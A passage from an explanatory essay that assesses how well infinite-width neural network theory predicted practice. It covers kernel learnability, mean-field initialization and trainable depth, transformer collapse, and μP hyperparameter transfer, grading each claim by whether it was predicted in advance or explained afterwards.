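E = E₀ Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ², with E₀ = m / (m − Σᵢ Lᵢ²)

The factor E₀ is at least one and accounts for the extra error that comes from fitting one particular random sample.

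If κ = 1, a pattern with λ = 9 has a learnability of 0.9, and 1% of its squared size remains as error before multiplying by E₀. A pattern with λ = 0.1 has a learnability of 0.09, and 83% remains. Each new training example adds exactly one to the total learnability, and the kernel divides that total among the patterns according to their λᵢ, regardless of which patterns the target contains.

The derivation treats the patterns' values on random inputs as independent Gaussian variables, which isn't true of photographs. The calculated errors still match experiments closely, as Simon and colleagues show by reproducing a comparison from the 2023 paper. The formulas need no fitted constants once the kernel and the target are known. The claim was *predicted in advance*, but it covers only kernel regression and networks deliberately kept lazy. For ordinary networks, the same formulas overestimate how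 much data training needs.

The kernel can still give useful information about ordinary networks if we only want to rank tasks by difficulty. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) compared tasks by how well their targets align with the network's kernel before training, meaning how much of the target lies in patterns with large λᵢ. This alignment was a good guide to which tasks were harder for real networks. The ranking was *predicted in advance*, since the alignment does not depend on the result of training, but a ranking is much weaker than a prediction of the error.

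### Why the limit fails when representations matter

The learnability formula shows why a fixed kernel wastes data. Suppose the inputs have 1,000 independent, identically distributed coordinates, and the target is the product of just two of them. A fully connected network starts with random weights that favour no direction, so its kernel gives the same λ, and therefore the same learnability, to all 499,500 products of two coordinates. These learnabilities sum to at most m, the number of training examples, so with 50,000 examples each is at most 0.1, and at least 81% of the squared error remains.

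A network that learns features can do better because its first-layer weights can turn towards the two coordinates that matter, and it then stops using data on the other 998. Simon and colleagues cite several proofs that nonlinear networks need fewer examples than kernels to learn targets with this sort of hidden structure.

In Lee and colleagues' image experiments, training the hidden layers did not improve accuracy in the kernel limit. The kernel for training only the last layer of a random network usually did slightly better than the neural tangent kernel, for example 78.0% accuracy versus 77.0% with pooling.

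The limit also removes one of the advantages of convolution. When an object moves across an image, a convolutional layer's response moves with it. In an infinitely wide network without pooling, this property provably has no effect on the output. Lee and colleagues checked this by shifting the test images. A very wide convolutional network lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected one. A narrower convolutional network with weight decay lost it much more slowly, which suggests that it had learned to use the property.

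Predictions from a fixed kernel can favor the wrong architecture. *Is deeper better?* (2020) describes an artificial classification task on which a network with seven hidden layers beat one with a single hidden layer when the learning rate was small, as the kernel predicted. When each network used its best learning rate, the network with one hidden layer did better.

### Fine-tuning language models

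Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, usually on a small dataset for a particular purpose. Simon and colleagues cite Malladi and colleagues (2023) and Ren and Sutherland (2025) as evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to linear. This is plausible because a pretrained model already has useful features, so its weights may not need to change much.

This result doesn't support the infinite-width kernel, because the kernel that matters in fine-tuning comes from the pretrained weights, which training has already shaped. Researchers can't calculate that kernel from the architecture alone and have to measure it on the actual model. The theory's linear approximation does carry over to fine-tuning, and some methods for tracing a model's outputs back to its training data also rely on it.

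Near-linear fine-tuning counts for now as *explained afterwards only*, because engineers were already fine-tuning models successfully and the infinite-width theorems concern random starting weights rather than pretrained ones. The grade would improve if researchers used the linear approximation to predict the results of fine-tuning runs in advance.

### Are real networks approximations to a better limit?

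Although the kernel limit fails, some other infinite limit may describe real networks. The discretization hypothesis, as Simon and colleagues call it, is that such a limit exists. They compare it to solving equations for heat or airflow on a grid, where a finer grid gives a smaller error. On this view, a real network is a noisy, coarse version of an infinite one that learns features, and adding units mainly reduces the approximation error. They suggest that the same may hold for depth, learning rate and other finite settings.

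Networks become more consistent as they grow, at least with μP, the scaling that keeps every layer learning. Simon and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 and 2025 in which a few spectral statistics (summaries of the eigenvalues of matrices measured during training) converged quickly as width increased. These statistics also roughly determined the best hyperparameters. Other studies find that larger and more accurate models represent the same inputs more similarly, but Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that this result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

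According to Simon and colleagues, one could refute the discretization hypothesis by showing that finite size brings a general benefit that nothing else can provide. Vyas and colleagues found that their networks did best at an intermediate width, which counts against the kernel limit but doesn't refute the hypothesis. They deliberately used the lazy scaling, where finite width helped by allowing feature learning, and μP allows feature learning even at infinite width.

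Defenders of the hypothesis can give the same reply about other apparent benefits. For instance, large learning rates steer training towards flatter regions of the loss, but Simon and colleagues report that gradient descent with infinitely small steps can closely reproduce this if it includes a penalty on curvature. The hypothesis is difficult to refute because its defenders can always hope that someone will find another way to get the benefit. A more testable version would predict how fast a specific quantity, such as the test loss, approaches its limiting value as the width grows.

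It is also unclear which limit real networks are supposed to approximate. In deep networks with shortcut connections between layers, theorists can shrink each layer's contribution in proportion to 1/L or 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. Both choices give a stable limit as L grows, but transformers, the networks behind modern language models, reach qualitatively different solutions under the two. Simon and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which limit matters more, and that the hypothesis is neither precise nor proven. The hypothesis rates as *explained afterwards only*, because practitioners had found that larger networks usually do better long before theorists offered this reason.

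## Did the theory tell engineers how to train very deep networks?

Infinite-width theory is more reliable before training starts, when the weights really are random and independent. Theorists have used it to study how to choose the starting weights so that a network with many layers can learn at all.

Very deep networks are hard to train because the input passes forward through every layer and the gradient passes back through all of them. If each layer shrinks the gradient by 10%, less than 1/30,000 of it remains after 100 layers, and if each layer enlarges it by 10%, it grows almost 14,000-fold. Researchers had described vanishing gradients by 1993, long before anyone had a theory of wide random networks.

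### How similarity changes from layer to layer

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied networks in which each of the n weights leading into a unit has variance σw²/n. Each unit also adds a random constant, its bias, with variance σb². In a wide layer, the sum that a unit computes before applying φ is Gaussian. Its variance q follows a simple rule from one layer to the next:

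qₗ₊₁ = σw² E[φ(√qₗ z)²] + σb²

Here z is a standard normal variable. When φ is tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, q usually settles at a fixed value q\* within about four layers.

Now feed two inputs through the same network, and let cₗ be the correlation between their sums at layer l. It equals 1 when the layer responds identically to both inputs and 0 when its responses are unrelated. Once q has settled,

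cₗ₊₁ = (σw² E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] + σb²) / q\*

where u₁ and u₂ are Gaussian with variance q\* and correlation cₗ. A pair of inputs at c = 1 stays there. The fate of a pair just below 1 depends on the slope of this map at 1:

χ₁ = σw² E[φ′(√q\* z)²]

A correlation of 1 − δ in one layer becomes roughly 1 − χ₁δ in the next. If χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where the representations of all inputs become more alike with depth until they are indistinguishable at the last layer. If χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, where the representations of two almost identical photographs diverge until they are no more alike than those of two different photographs. For tanh networks without biases, the boundary between the phases is at σw² = 1. Poole and colleagues found that the maps closely matched simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer.

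### The limit on trainable depth

Later in 2016, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, in *Deep Information Propagation*, used the same map to estimate how deep a network can be and still train. The gap between cₗ and its final value shrinks roughly as e^(−l/ξ), where ξ is a depth scale measured in layers. In the ordered phase,

ξ = −1 / ln χ₁

ξ is about 9.5 layers when χ₁ = 0.9, about 100 when χ₁ = 0.99, and infinite at the boundary, where χ₁ = 1. Backpropagation also multiplies the mean squared gradient by χ₁ at each layer, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one.

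Schoenholz and colleagues reasoned that a network can learn only if information about its inputs reaches the output. They trained fully connected networks with 10 to 300 layers on MNIST handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, varying σw² from 1 to 4 with σb² fixed at 0.05. The networks trained when their depth was below about 6ξ. The same limit held for both datasets, two versions of gradient descent and different training times. That limit would be about 57 layers at χ₁ = 0.9.

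The factor of 6 came from the data. It means that training can tolerate a roughly 400-fold loss of signal, and Schoenholz and colleagues did not know why. But the theory did predict how the depth limit varies with the initial weights.

It also predicted that dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, removes the boundary between the phases and makes ξ finite for every choice of weights. This happens because two copies of the same input lose different units, so their correlation falls below 1 in the next layer. In the experiments, dropping just 1% of units limited training to networks of about 100 layers. *Mean field theory for deep dropout networks* (2019) later described the trainable depth with dropout more precisely.

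### Ten thousand layers

Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, extended the theory to convolutional networks. The boundary between order and chaos is in the same place as for fully connected networks, and the same depth limit of 6ξ matched experiments on MNIST at depths from 10 to 600. Because the factor of 6 was fitted to fully connected networks, this match is stronger evidence than the original fit. The grade for the trainable-depth formula is *predicted in advance*, although several of the same researchers ran both tests.

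Setting χ₁ = 1 controls only the average squared stretch. Suppose a layer stretches small changes in one direction by a factor of 1.2 and shrinks them in another by 0.75. The mean of the squares is about 1, but if the directions line up in every layer, 50 layers stretch the first more than 9,000-fold and shrink the second to almost nothing. A network has dynamical isometry when it stretches or shrinks small changes by a factor close to 1 in every direction. Earlier work on fully connected networks had shown that independent Gaussian weights can't achieve this, but orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths, can.

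Xiao and colleagues worked out how to build random convolutional filters with the same property. They then trained two 4,000-layer networks on MNIST. The one initialized with orthogonal weights reached 95% accuracy after 10,000 steps, while the one initialized with Gaussian weights was still below 60% after 90,000.

Very deep networks with orthogonal filters fit the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, but their test accuracy fell with depth. The theory suggested that this happened because spreading the initial weights across a filter averages away spatial detail at each layer. Xiao and colleagues therefore set every initial weight to zero except those at the filter's centre, which they called Delta-Orthogonal initialization. With it, they trained a 10,000-layer tanh network to 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, without batch normalization or skip connections. A 2,048-layer network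 with the spread-out orthogonal filters reached only about 70% on CIFAR-10.

The 82% is low partly because the first layers shrank the images to save computation. A 50-layer network that kept them at full size reached 89.9%, about the same as the best tanh result Xiao and colleagues could find. Extra depth did not help beyond tens or hundreds of layers. The researchers concluded that skip connections and batch normalization probably improve the model itself as well as make it easier to train.

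### What engineers already had

Engineers already had several ways of training deep networks when Poole and colleagues published their maps. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio had proposed scaling the initial weights to a layer's width so that signals and gradients keep their size. Kaiming He and colleagues adapted the rule to ReLU networks in 2015. The slope of a ReLU is 1 for half of its random inputs and 0 for the rest, so χ₁ = σw²/2 and the boundary lies at σw² = 2, which is the setting that He and colleagues had proposed and engineers were already using.

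Two other inventions date from 2015. Batch normalization rescales each unit's sum using its mean and spread over the current batch of examples. Residual networks add skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. With both, image classifiers reached hundreds of layers, and even a thousand, before the theory offered a way to train such deep networks without them.

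The theory explains initialization rules that engineers were already using. Its new contributions were the depth limit for networks away from the boundary, the effect of dropout, and a recipe for training extremely deep networks without skip connections or normalization.

### Batch normalization and exploding gradients

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, who introduced batch normalization, conjectured that it might make each layer nearly preserve the size of small changes to its input. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) showed that in wide fully connected networks without skip connections, batch normalization instead makes the gradient at initialization explode with depth. This happens for any common activation function, whatever the initial weight variance.

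For a ReLU network with large batches, the squared gradient grows by a factor of π/(π − 1), or about 1.47, per layer. After 50 layers, the gradient itself is over 14,000 times larger. Yang and colleagues trained such networks on MNIST and found that they failed beyond about 50 layers, whatever the batch size. The corresponding ξ is 2.6 layers, so this limit is closer to 16ξ than to 6ξ. The multiple appears to depend on the network type, which weakens the claim that ξ alone gives the trainable depth.

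Networks of 10 to 50 layers trained even though their gradients exploded at first. After one step of gradient descent, the layers with huge gradients also had much larger weights. Batch normalization cancels the effect of weight size on a layer's output, so larger weights lead to smaller gradients, and the gradients evened out. In deeper networks, the early layers barely changed after that step.

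Yang and colleagues used the theory to find ways to reduce the explosion, such as making the activation function nearly linear at the start of training. Their predicted depth limits matched these experiments too. George Philipp and Jaime Carbonell had already seen gradients explode in deep batch-normalized networks in 2018, so this result counts as *explained afterwards, then predicted something new*. The result had little bearing on the deepest image classifiers, which already used skip connections.

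Researchers kept trying to remove the remaining obstacles to training very deep networks. *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (2023) studies batch normalization without gradient explosion. It cites deep kernel shaping, a method for training deep networks quickly without skip connections or normalization.

### Transformers before training

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a list of numbers. Its attention layers replace each token with a weighted average of transformed versions of all the tokens. A layer finds the weights by computing a score for each pair of tokens, taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. So the theory has to track how similar the tokens in one sequence become to each other, as well as how similar two inputs become.

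*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) describes rank collapse and entropy collapse. In rank collapse, every token ends up with the same representation. In entropy collapse, nearly all the attention weight goes to a few tokens that the random initial weights happen to favour, regardless of the text.

Which failure threatens depends on the spread of the initial scores, and a rough calculation gives the threshold. Suppose there are T tokens and the scores are Gaussian with standard deviation s. High scores are rare but have large exponentials, and these two effects balance at a score of about s², where most of the total would come from if there were unlimited tokens. The highest of T scores is only about s√(2 ln T). If s² is below that, many tokens contribute and the average is nearly uniform. If s² is above it, the few highest scores dominate.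 The two are equal when

s = √(2 ln T)

For 1,024 tokens, this gives a threshold of 3.7. Giorlandino and Goldt derive the threshold precisely by treating each row of attention weights as a random energy model, which the physicist Bernard Derrida introduced in 1981 to study disordered systems. In sequences of realistic length, the change is gradual and begins at about half the threshold.

The paper recommends keeping the initial scores below the threshold and making skip connections strong enough to prevent rank collapse. Its theory gives the minimum skip-connection strength for any depth. In tests on a 60-layer transformer modelled on BERT, a 2018 language model, using a dataset of simple stories, the versions that started in either collapse regime failed to train, as predicted.

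Other researchers had documented rank collapse by 2021, and had observed entropy collapse and proposed a remedy by 2023, before the theory explained either failure. The predicted map of trainable settings was new, so the theory again rates as *explained afterwards, then predicted something new*. But the tests were small, and the formulas are exact only for transformers in which each token can draw on the whole sequence, whereas models that generate text let each token draw only on earlier ones.

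In *Transformers Get Stable*, Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024) derived formulas for the size of signals and gradients in every part of a transformer, with real text as input. The formulas had a median error of 5.2% across entire untrained models. They also account for some problems that engineers had met. For instance, doubling the usual size of the weights that produce the attention scores made gradients grow 10,000-fold in a 192-layer model. Dropout limits depth in fully connected networks, but it is useful in transformers because it stops the tokens from becoming identical.

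Kedia and colleagues used their formulas to design DeepScaleLM, an initialization scheme that keeps signals and gradients at a constant size. It allowed them to train transformers with 1,000 layers. Their deeper models outperformed shallower ones with more parameters on language, speech and image tasks.

*Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) reports that a simplified image transformer trained on CIFAR-10 was more accurate when each layer started with its own random matrix for transforming the tokens than when every layer started with the identity matrix. Engineers already generally start from random weights, so this result supports existing practice.

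### Effect on practice

The best evidence from a large model comes from Kedia and colleagues, who compared their formulas with a transformer of 30 billion parameters and 64 layers. After 150,000 training steps, its gradients still grew from layer to layer as the formulas predict. This shows that a theory of untrained networks can describe a large trained one, but it doesn't show that the model's builders used the theory to choose its initial weights.

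Adoption is easier to show in software. TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library, includes the orthogonal filters that Xiao and colleagues constructed. But few people may use them, and Xiao and colleagues' results gave engineers little reason to give up skip connections or normalization.

The theory's effect on how engineers initialize and stabilize deep networks rates as *explained afterwards only*, because the methods that made very deep networks practical to train came before it. The grade would rise to *changed practice* if the developers of a large model credited these formulas for its initial weights. Besides setting the initial weights, engineers also have to choose a learning rate that suits the network's width and depth.

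## Did the theory change how learning rates are set for large models?

Engineers usually find a good learning rate by training the same network several times with different values and keeping the best. Training a very large model costs too much to repeat, so they tune smaller models and guess how the learning rate should change with size.

A bad guess can ruin the model. Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, trained transformers of three widths with the usual scaling of initial weights and tried five learning rates on each. These were the losses on text held back from training:

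| Width | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.84 | 3.76 | 3.71 | 3.88 | 4.03 |
| 512 | 3.01 | 2.97 | 2.99 | 3.38 | 7.40 |
| 2,048 | 2.74 | 2.90 | 7.25 | 7.48 | 7.31 |

The best learning rate was 0.016 at width 128, 0.004 at width 512, and 0.001, the lowest value tested, at width 2,048. Copying 0.016 from the narrowest model to the widest would have given a loss of 7.25 instead of 2.74.

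Yang and Hu's maximal update parametrization (μP) is meant to make such copying safe. Their 2020 derivation covered only stochastic gradient descent. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models. The paper proposed tuning a small model under μP and using the same settings on a large one, a method known as hyperparameter transfer.

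### Deriving the rules

Take a network with two hidden layers of n units each. Input weights lead from the data to the first hidden layer, hidden weights lead from the first hidden layer to the second, and output weights lead from there to the output. For each group, we can choose three exponents:

- a fixed multiplier n^(−a) in front of the weights
- a typical initial weight of n^(−b), so that the initial variance is n^(−2b)
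- a learning rate proportional to n^(−c)

The exponents should keep every unit's sum about the same size at any width and let each layer's updates change that sum by an amount that doesn't depend on width. The output must not grow with width.

One exponent is redundant under Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so a step changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, however large the gradient is. If we double the multiplier and halve both the initial weights and the learning rate, the network computes the same function throughout training. We can therefore set a = 0 for every group and solve for b and c.

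The rest follows from how a sum of n terms grows: like √n if their signs are random, and like n if they agree.

**Input weights.** Each unit in the first hidden layer adds up a fixed number of inputs, however wide the layer is. Its sum stays the same size if neither the initial weights nor the learning rate depends on n, so b = 0 and c = 0.

Each unit in the second layer adds up n terms with random signs at initialization, so the sum has size √n · n^(−b). This stays at 1 if b = ½, which means the hidden weights have an initial variance of 1/n.

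The updates add up differently. The gradient for the weight from unit j to unit i is δᵢxⱼ, where xⱼ is unit j's activation and δᵢ measures how the loss responds to unit i. Adam's first step is therefore about −η · sign(δᵢ) · sign(xⱼ). When the same input comes through again, the change in unit i's sum is

−η · sign(δᵢ) · Σⱼ |xⱼ|

All n terms have the same sign, so the change has size n · n^(−c), which doesn't depend on the width n if c = 1. Later inputs differ, but their activations usually resemble the earlier ones enough that the sum still grows in proportion to n.

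**Output weights.** The same argument gives c = 1. The initial size requires b = 1, which means a variance of 1/n², so the output of a wide network starts close to zero. If the signs of the terms stayed random, b = ½ would be enough. But gradient descent soon moves each activation xⱼ in a direction that depends on the sign of its output weight vⱼ, so the terms vⱼΔxⱼ agree in sign and add up to n · n^(−b), which grows with n unless b is at least 1.

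Attention scores need a similar correction. To compute each score, the model multiplies two lists of d numbers entry by entry and adds the results. Engineers normally divide the sum by √d, which is right while the two lists are uncorrelated. Training makes them correlated, so μP divides by d instead.

| Weights | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, μP | Adam learning rate, standard | Adam learning rate, μP |
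|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden | 1/n | 1/n | 1 | 1/n |
| Output | 1/n | 1/n² | 1 | 1/n |

The table shows only how each quantity depends on width. Engineers still choose the constants, usually by tuning the small model.

### From width 256 to width 8,192

Suppose an engineer finds that a learning rate of 0.001 works best for a transformer of width 256, and plans to train one 32 times wider. We can choose the constants so that μP and the standard scaling are identical at width 256.

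The word embeddings, which are a transformer's input weights, keep the learning rate of 0.001. The learning rate for the hidden weights falls to 0.001/32, or about 0.00003, and their typical initial size falls from 0.0625 to 0.011, as it would under the standard scaling. The output weights get the same lower learning rate, but their typical initial size falls to 0.002 instead of 0.011.

If activations have a size of about 1, one step at width 256 with a learning rate of 0.001 changes a hidden unit's sum by up to 256 × 0.001, or about 0.26. At width 8,192, the same learning rate would change the sum by up to 8.2, far more than its original size. Under μP, the limit at width 8,192 is also about 0.26.

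The engineer could instead lower the learning rate for the whole network to 0.00003, but the word embeddings would then learn 32 times more slowly, because the changes to them don't add up across the width. No single learning rate suits every layer of a very wide network. In *Tensor Programs V*, a transformer of width 8,192 did better with μP than with the best single learning rate under the standard scaling.

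### Why the best settings should carry over

Suppose a network's performance depends on c(x₁ + … + xₙ), where the x's are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. The best value of c shrinks as n grows, because the sum typically gets larger. If we write c = α/√n, the scaled sum approaches a Gaussian with standard deviation α, by the central limit theorem. The best α therefore converges as n grows, so we can find it at a small n and reuse it at larger n. μP does the same for all the scaling choices in a network at once.

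This argument guarantees the same best settings only for networks that are wide enough, and it doesn't give the width required. Yang, Hu and colleagues pointed out that copying settings from a small model to a large one is useful only if the two have the same best settings while the small model's loss is still much worse. If its loss were about as good, there would be no reason to train the large model. In their language-model experiments a width of about 256 was usually enough, but they could not explain why the best settings converge at much smaller widths than the loss does.

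### The first tests

The first experiments used fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. With the standard scaling, the best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192, but with μP it stayed the same.

They then compared transfer with direct tuning on a translation model with 40 million parameters. With a fixed computing budget, they could try five random settings on the full model or 64 on a version with a quarter of the width. They repeated the search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 with transfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. Transfer was also more reliable, with a 25th-percentile score of 35.27 compared with 33.62. When they copied settings without μP, training diverged.

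Tuning hyperparameters on a 13-million-parameter model reduced the test loss of BERT-large, a 350-million-parameter language model, from 1.731 to 1.683. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once.

The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The researchers searched for settings on a model with a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters, 1/168 the size. They trained this small model 467 times with random settings, 350 times on 4 billion tokens and 117 times on 16 billion. The full model was to train on 300 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the search used only about 7% as much compute as the final run.

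The resulting model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings. On most evaluation tasks, it performed about as well as the original 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model.

The comparison with the new run doesn't show how much of the improvement μP caused, because the two models differed in other ways. The baseline mistakenly used a different method of encoding word positions. The μP model diverged repeatedly in 16-bit arithmetic, so the team trained it in 32-bit, while the baseline used 16-bit. The two models' learning rates also fell on different schedules. The search covered six settings, including the scale of the initial weights and of the embeddings, so some of the gain may come from tuning more settings rather than from μP. The experiment does show that a search that uses little compute can produce a good large model.

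Researchers can also transfer settings from a large model to a small one, which helps with debugging. In a separate project, a language model with 6 billion parameters kept failing partway through training. The team converted its settings to a model with 100 million parameters, which failed in the same way, and fixed the problem by retuning the small model.

### Who uses it

Several developers have published training methods that include μP. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn et al., 2025) lists Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A among the models that used variants of it.

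The evidence for the best-known commercial models is weaker. The GPT-4 technical report cites *Tensor Programs V*, some of whose contributors worked at OpenAI, and a former OpenAI employee has written on social media that the company probably used the paper's method. Neither shows that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with it. Meta used an internal technique, MetaP, for Llama 4, and configuration files for Grok-2 suggest that xAI used μP. Kosson and colleagues infer only that these companies probably scale learning rates in a similar way.

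Adoption of μP is far from universal. Lingle wrote in 2024 that few developers had taken it up, perhaps because it is complicated to implement and comes in many variants, but a year later Kosson and colleagues described it as a cornerstone of efficient training at scale. Some developers, including DeepSeek, instead train many small models, fit a power law to their best learning rates and extrapolate to larger models.

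### Independent tests of transfer

Lingle ran the most systematic early independent check. He trained 24-layer transformers of widths 128, 512 and 2,048, the largest with 1.2 billion parameters, and swept learning rates for more than a dozen design variations. With μP, the best learning rate at width 128 was also the best at the two larger widths. This held when he changed the learning-rate schedule, the activation function or the batch size (four times larger or smaller, with a standard adjustment to the learning rate). It also held for multi-query attention, in which several attention heads share some of their calculations so the model runs faster.

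He also found cases where the best learning rate didn't transfer. It failed to transfer when the normalization layers had trainable scale factors, even though he set their learning rates as *Tensor Programs V* prescribes. With the common form of weight decay, the best learning rate for the smallest model was wrong for the larger ones. The smallest model's best rate also failed to transfer with the Lion optimizer, but this turned out to be noise, and averaging three runs fixed it.

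A larger experiment used models with up to 10 billion parameters, and the learning rate transferred in most settings across the whole study. Each learning rate in the sweeps was four times the one before, so the true optimum could have drifted by nearly a factor of two without changing which tested rate performed best.

### Are all the rules necessary?

*Tensor Programs V* argues that μP is the only scaling of its kind that allows transfer across width. Everett and colleagues disputed this in 2024. They kept the standard initial weights and changed only each layer's learning rate. According to Kosson and colleagues, Everett's team found that this method transfers at least as well as full μP, without μP's special treatment of the output layer and attention. Lingle also found that the best learning rate transferred when he used the standard initial variance of 1/n for the output weights.

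The extra rules seem to come from the derivation's assumption that the activations line up almost perfectly with the output weights during training. That assumption is why the initial variance of those weights is set to 1/n². If the activations line up only weakly, the output grows more slowly than predicted, and a larger initial variance is safe.

Everett and colleagues also attributed much of μP's success in the GPT-3 experiment to the number of settings tuned. An informal replication in 2026 tuned only the overall learning rate, using four-layer transformers with widths from 256 to 4,096. The simplified version beat full μP at every width. Compared with standard scaling, it did no better at width 256, but its final loss was 5% lower at width 4,096. So the layer-by-layer learning rates seem to matter most, and they are the part that comes directly from counting how updates add up.

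### Weight decay

Kosson and colleagues agree that transfer works in practice but argue that it works for a different reason than the derivation gives.

The usual optimizer for language models is AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay. In its most common form, it multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. Meanwhile the updates keep making the weights larger. If each step adds a random change of size η to a weight of typical size w, then w² grows by about η² per step and the decay removes about 2ηλw². These balance when w² = η/(2λ), so the size of an update relative to the weight settles at

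η/w = √(2ηλ)

After enough training, the learning rate and the decay therefore matter only through their product.

When a network is made 16 times wider, μP divides the learning rate η for the hidden weights by 16. If the weight decay λ stays the same, the relative updates settle at a quarter of their previous size. This agrees with the theory, since μP makes the initial weights 4 times smaller and the updates 16 times smaller. But several groups have found that the best learning rate transfers better if λ is also multiplied by 16, a variant known as independent weight decay. This keeps ηλ constant, so the relative updates late in training stay the same size, which contradicts μP.

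To find out why the variant works, Kosson and colleagues trained language models with the LLaMA architecture and measured how strongly each weight update changed a layer's output. The derivation assumes that updates line up with a layer's inputs at any width, while the random initial weights line up less and less as the layer widens. They found that this was true only briefly at the start of training. The weights and updates soon had about the same alignment at every width, so from then on the relative updates had to be the same at every width.

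One reason is the size of the batch. An update combines the contributions of every token in the batch. A token's own contribution lines up perfectly with its input, but if the tokens are unrelated, the others point in roughly random directions. The combined effect of the others is then about √(B/n) times as large, where B is the number of tokens and n is the number of inputs to the layer. Kosson and colleagues used about a million tokens per batch and layers with at most 6,144 inputs, so the other tokens had about 13 times as much effect. The infinite-width limit assumes instead that the width is much larger than the batch.

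In their account, μP with independent weight decay mainly acts as a warmup, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually. The relative updates in the wider network start at 1/16 of their size without μP and then catch up. A longer linear warmup did not have the same benefit. But when the researchers replaced μP's learning-rate scaling with an exponential warmup, the learning rate sometimes transferred about as well, though training was less stable at high learning rates.

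Their experiments used models of about one billion parameters, so the balance might differ in much larger ones. Weight decay also isn't a complete answer. When Lingle fixed the strength of independent weight decay, the best learning rate did not transfer, though the best combination of learning rate and decay appeared to. Kosson and colleagues still consider μP with independent weight decay valid and practical.

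### Adding layers

Yang, Hu and colleagues found that settings usually transferred across depth as well as width, as long as the small model had at least about four layers and each block normalized its input rather than its output. But the best scale for the initial weights changed with depth, and they had no theory for that.

The same kind of counting can show how the learning rate should change with depth. In a network with L layers and skip connections, suppose we multiply each layer's contribution by L^(−α). Updates in different layers tend to push the output in the same direction, so at a fixed learning rate their combined effect is proportional to L · L^(−α). To keep this effect the same at every depth, the learning rate has to be proportional to L^(α−1). This doesn't depend on depth when α = 1, but it falls as 1/√L when α = ½. In that case, a network with 16 times as many layers needs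 a learning rate a quarter as large.

These two values correspond to the two infinite-depth limits that theorists have not been able to choose between. Yang and others proposed α = ½ in 2024, but Lingle notes that their derivation covers only blocks with one linear layer, while transformer blocks have two. In 2025, Dey and colleagues published CompleteP, which uses α = 1 for transformers. In the 2026 replication, learning rates transferred across depth with CompleteP, but α = ½ worked better when the replication combined the depth rules with the simplified width scaling. The right exponent may therefore depend on the rest of the scheme.

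### Would engineers have found the rule without infinite-width theory?

The derivation above uses only how sums grow. *Tensor Programs V* illustrates the problem with a linear network that has one hidden layer and a single input. Under the standard scaling, its output after one step of gradient descent includes the sum of the squares of n weights of size 1, which is about n. Anyone who worked through this example could have concluded that learning rates need to depend on width.

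Lingle's first table supports a similar objection about experiments. The best learning rate under the standard scaling fell by a factor of 16 when the width grew by a factor of 16, as μP's 1/n rule for the hidden weights would suggest. Someone could have guessed this rule from three small models, without the theory. Engineers had also made some progress by trial and error. GPT-3's developers lowered the learning rate for larger models, and Google's developers trained the T5 language models, from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, with a single set of hyperparameters. Yang, Hu and colleagues suggest that this worked because T5's optimizer, Adafactor, happens to scale its updates closer to the μP rule than Adam does.

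These objections show that the rule doesn't depend on the full mathematical theory, but they are weaker evidence that engineers would have found it without the theory. Fitting the best overall learning rate would have given one number per model, not separate rules for word embeddings and hidden weights. In the 2026 replication, those separate rules lowered loss by 5% at width 4,096. The linear example is also a simple infinite-width argument, because it considers what happens to a network as n grows. Engineers had trained wide networks for years without asking that question in this form, and the rules appeared only after Yang and Hu had studied the limit.

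The empirical approach has an advantage for settings that μP doesn't cover. μP gives no rule for how the learning rate should change with the amount of training data, and it can't transfer dropout or other settings that mainly prevent overfitting. DeepSeek's fit lowers the learning rate by about a quarter for each tenfold increase in the total computation used in training. A developer can use both methods together.

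### Grading the case

The grade for Adam's layer-by-layer learning rates is *changed practice*. Theorists derived them before engineers had found them, the formulas contain no fitted exponents, and developers of several published models adopted them. The grade is based on those models because it is unclear whether OpenAI used μP. Lingle found transfer in cleaner experiments, so the grade doesn't depend on the GPT-3 comparison either.

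The theory predicted in advance that the best learning rate stays the same as width grows. The infinite-width limit dates from 2020, the first large tests from 2022, and Lingle's independent tests from 2024. The exceptions Lingle found make the method less reliable but don't contradict the general pattern.

If Kosson and colleagues are right, the theory *predicted wrongly* that μP keeps every layer of a large language model learning at the right speed throughout training. μP's assumptions hold at the start, but after that it is mostly weight decay that keeps the layers learning at the right speed. μP may therefore matter less if developers switch to optimizers that control the size of updates in other ways. Kosson and colleagues suggest that Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, may avoid much of the problem.

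## Which other training methods came out of the theory?

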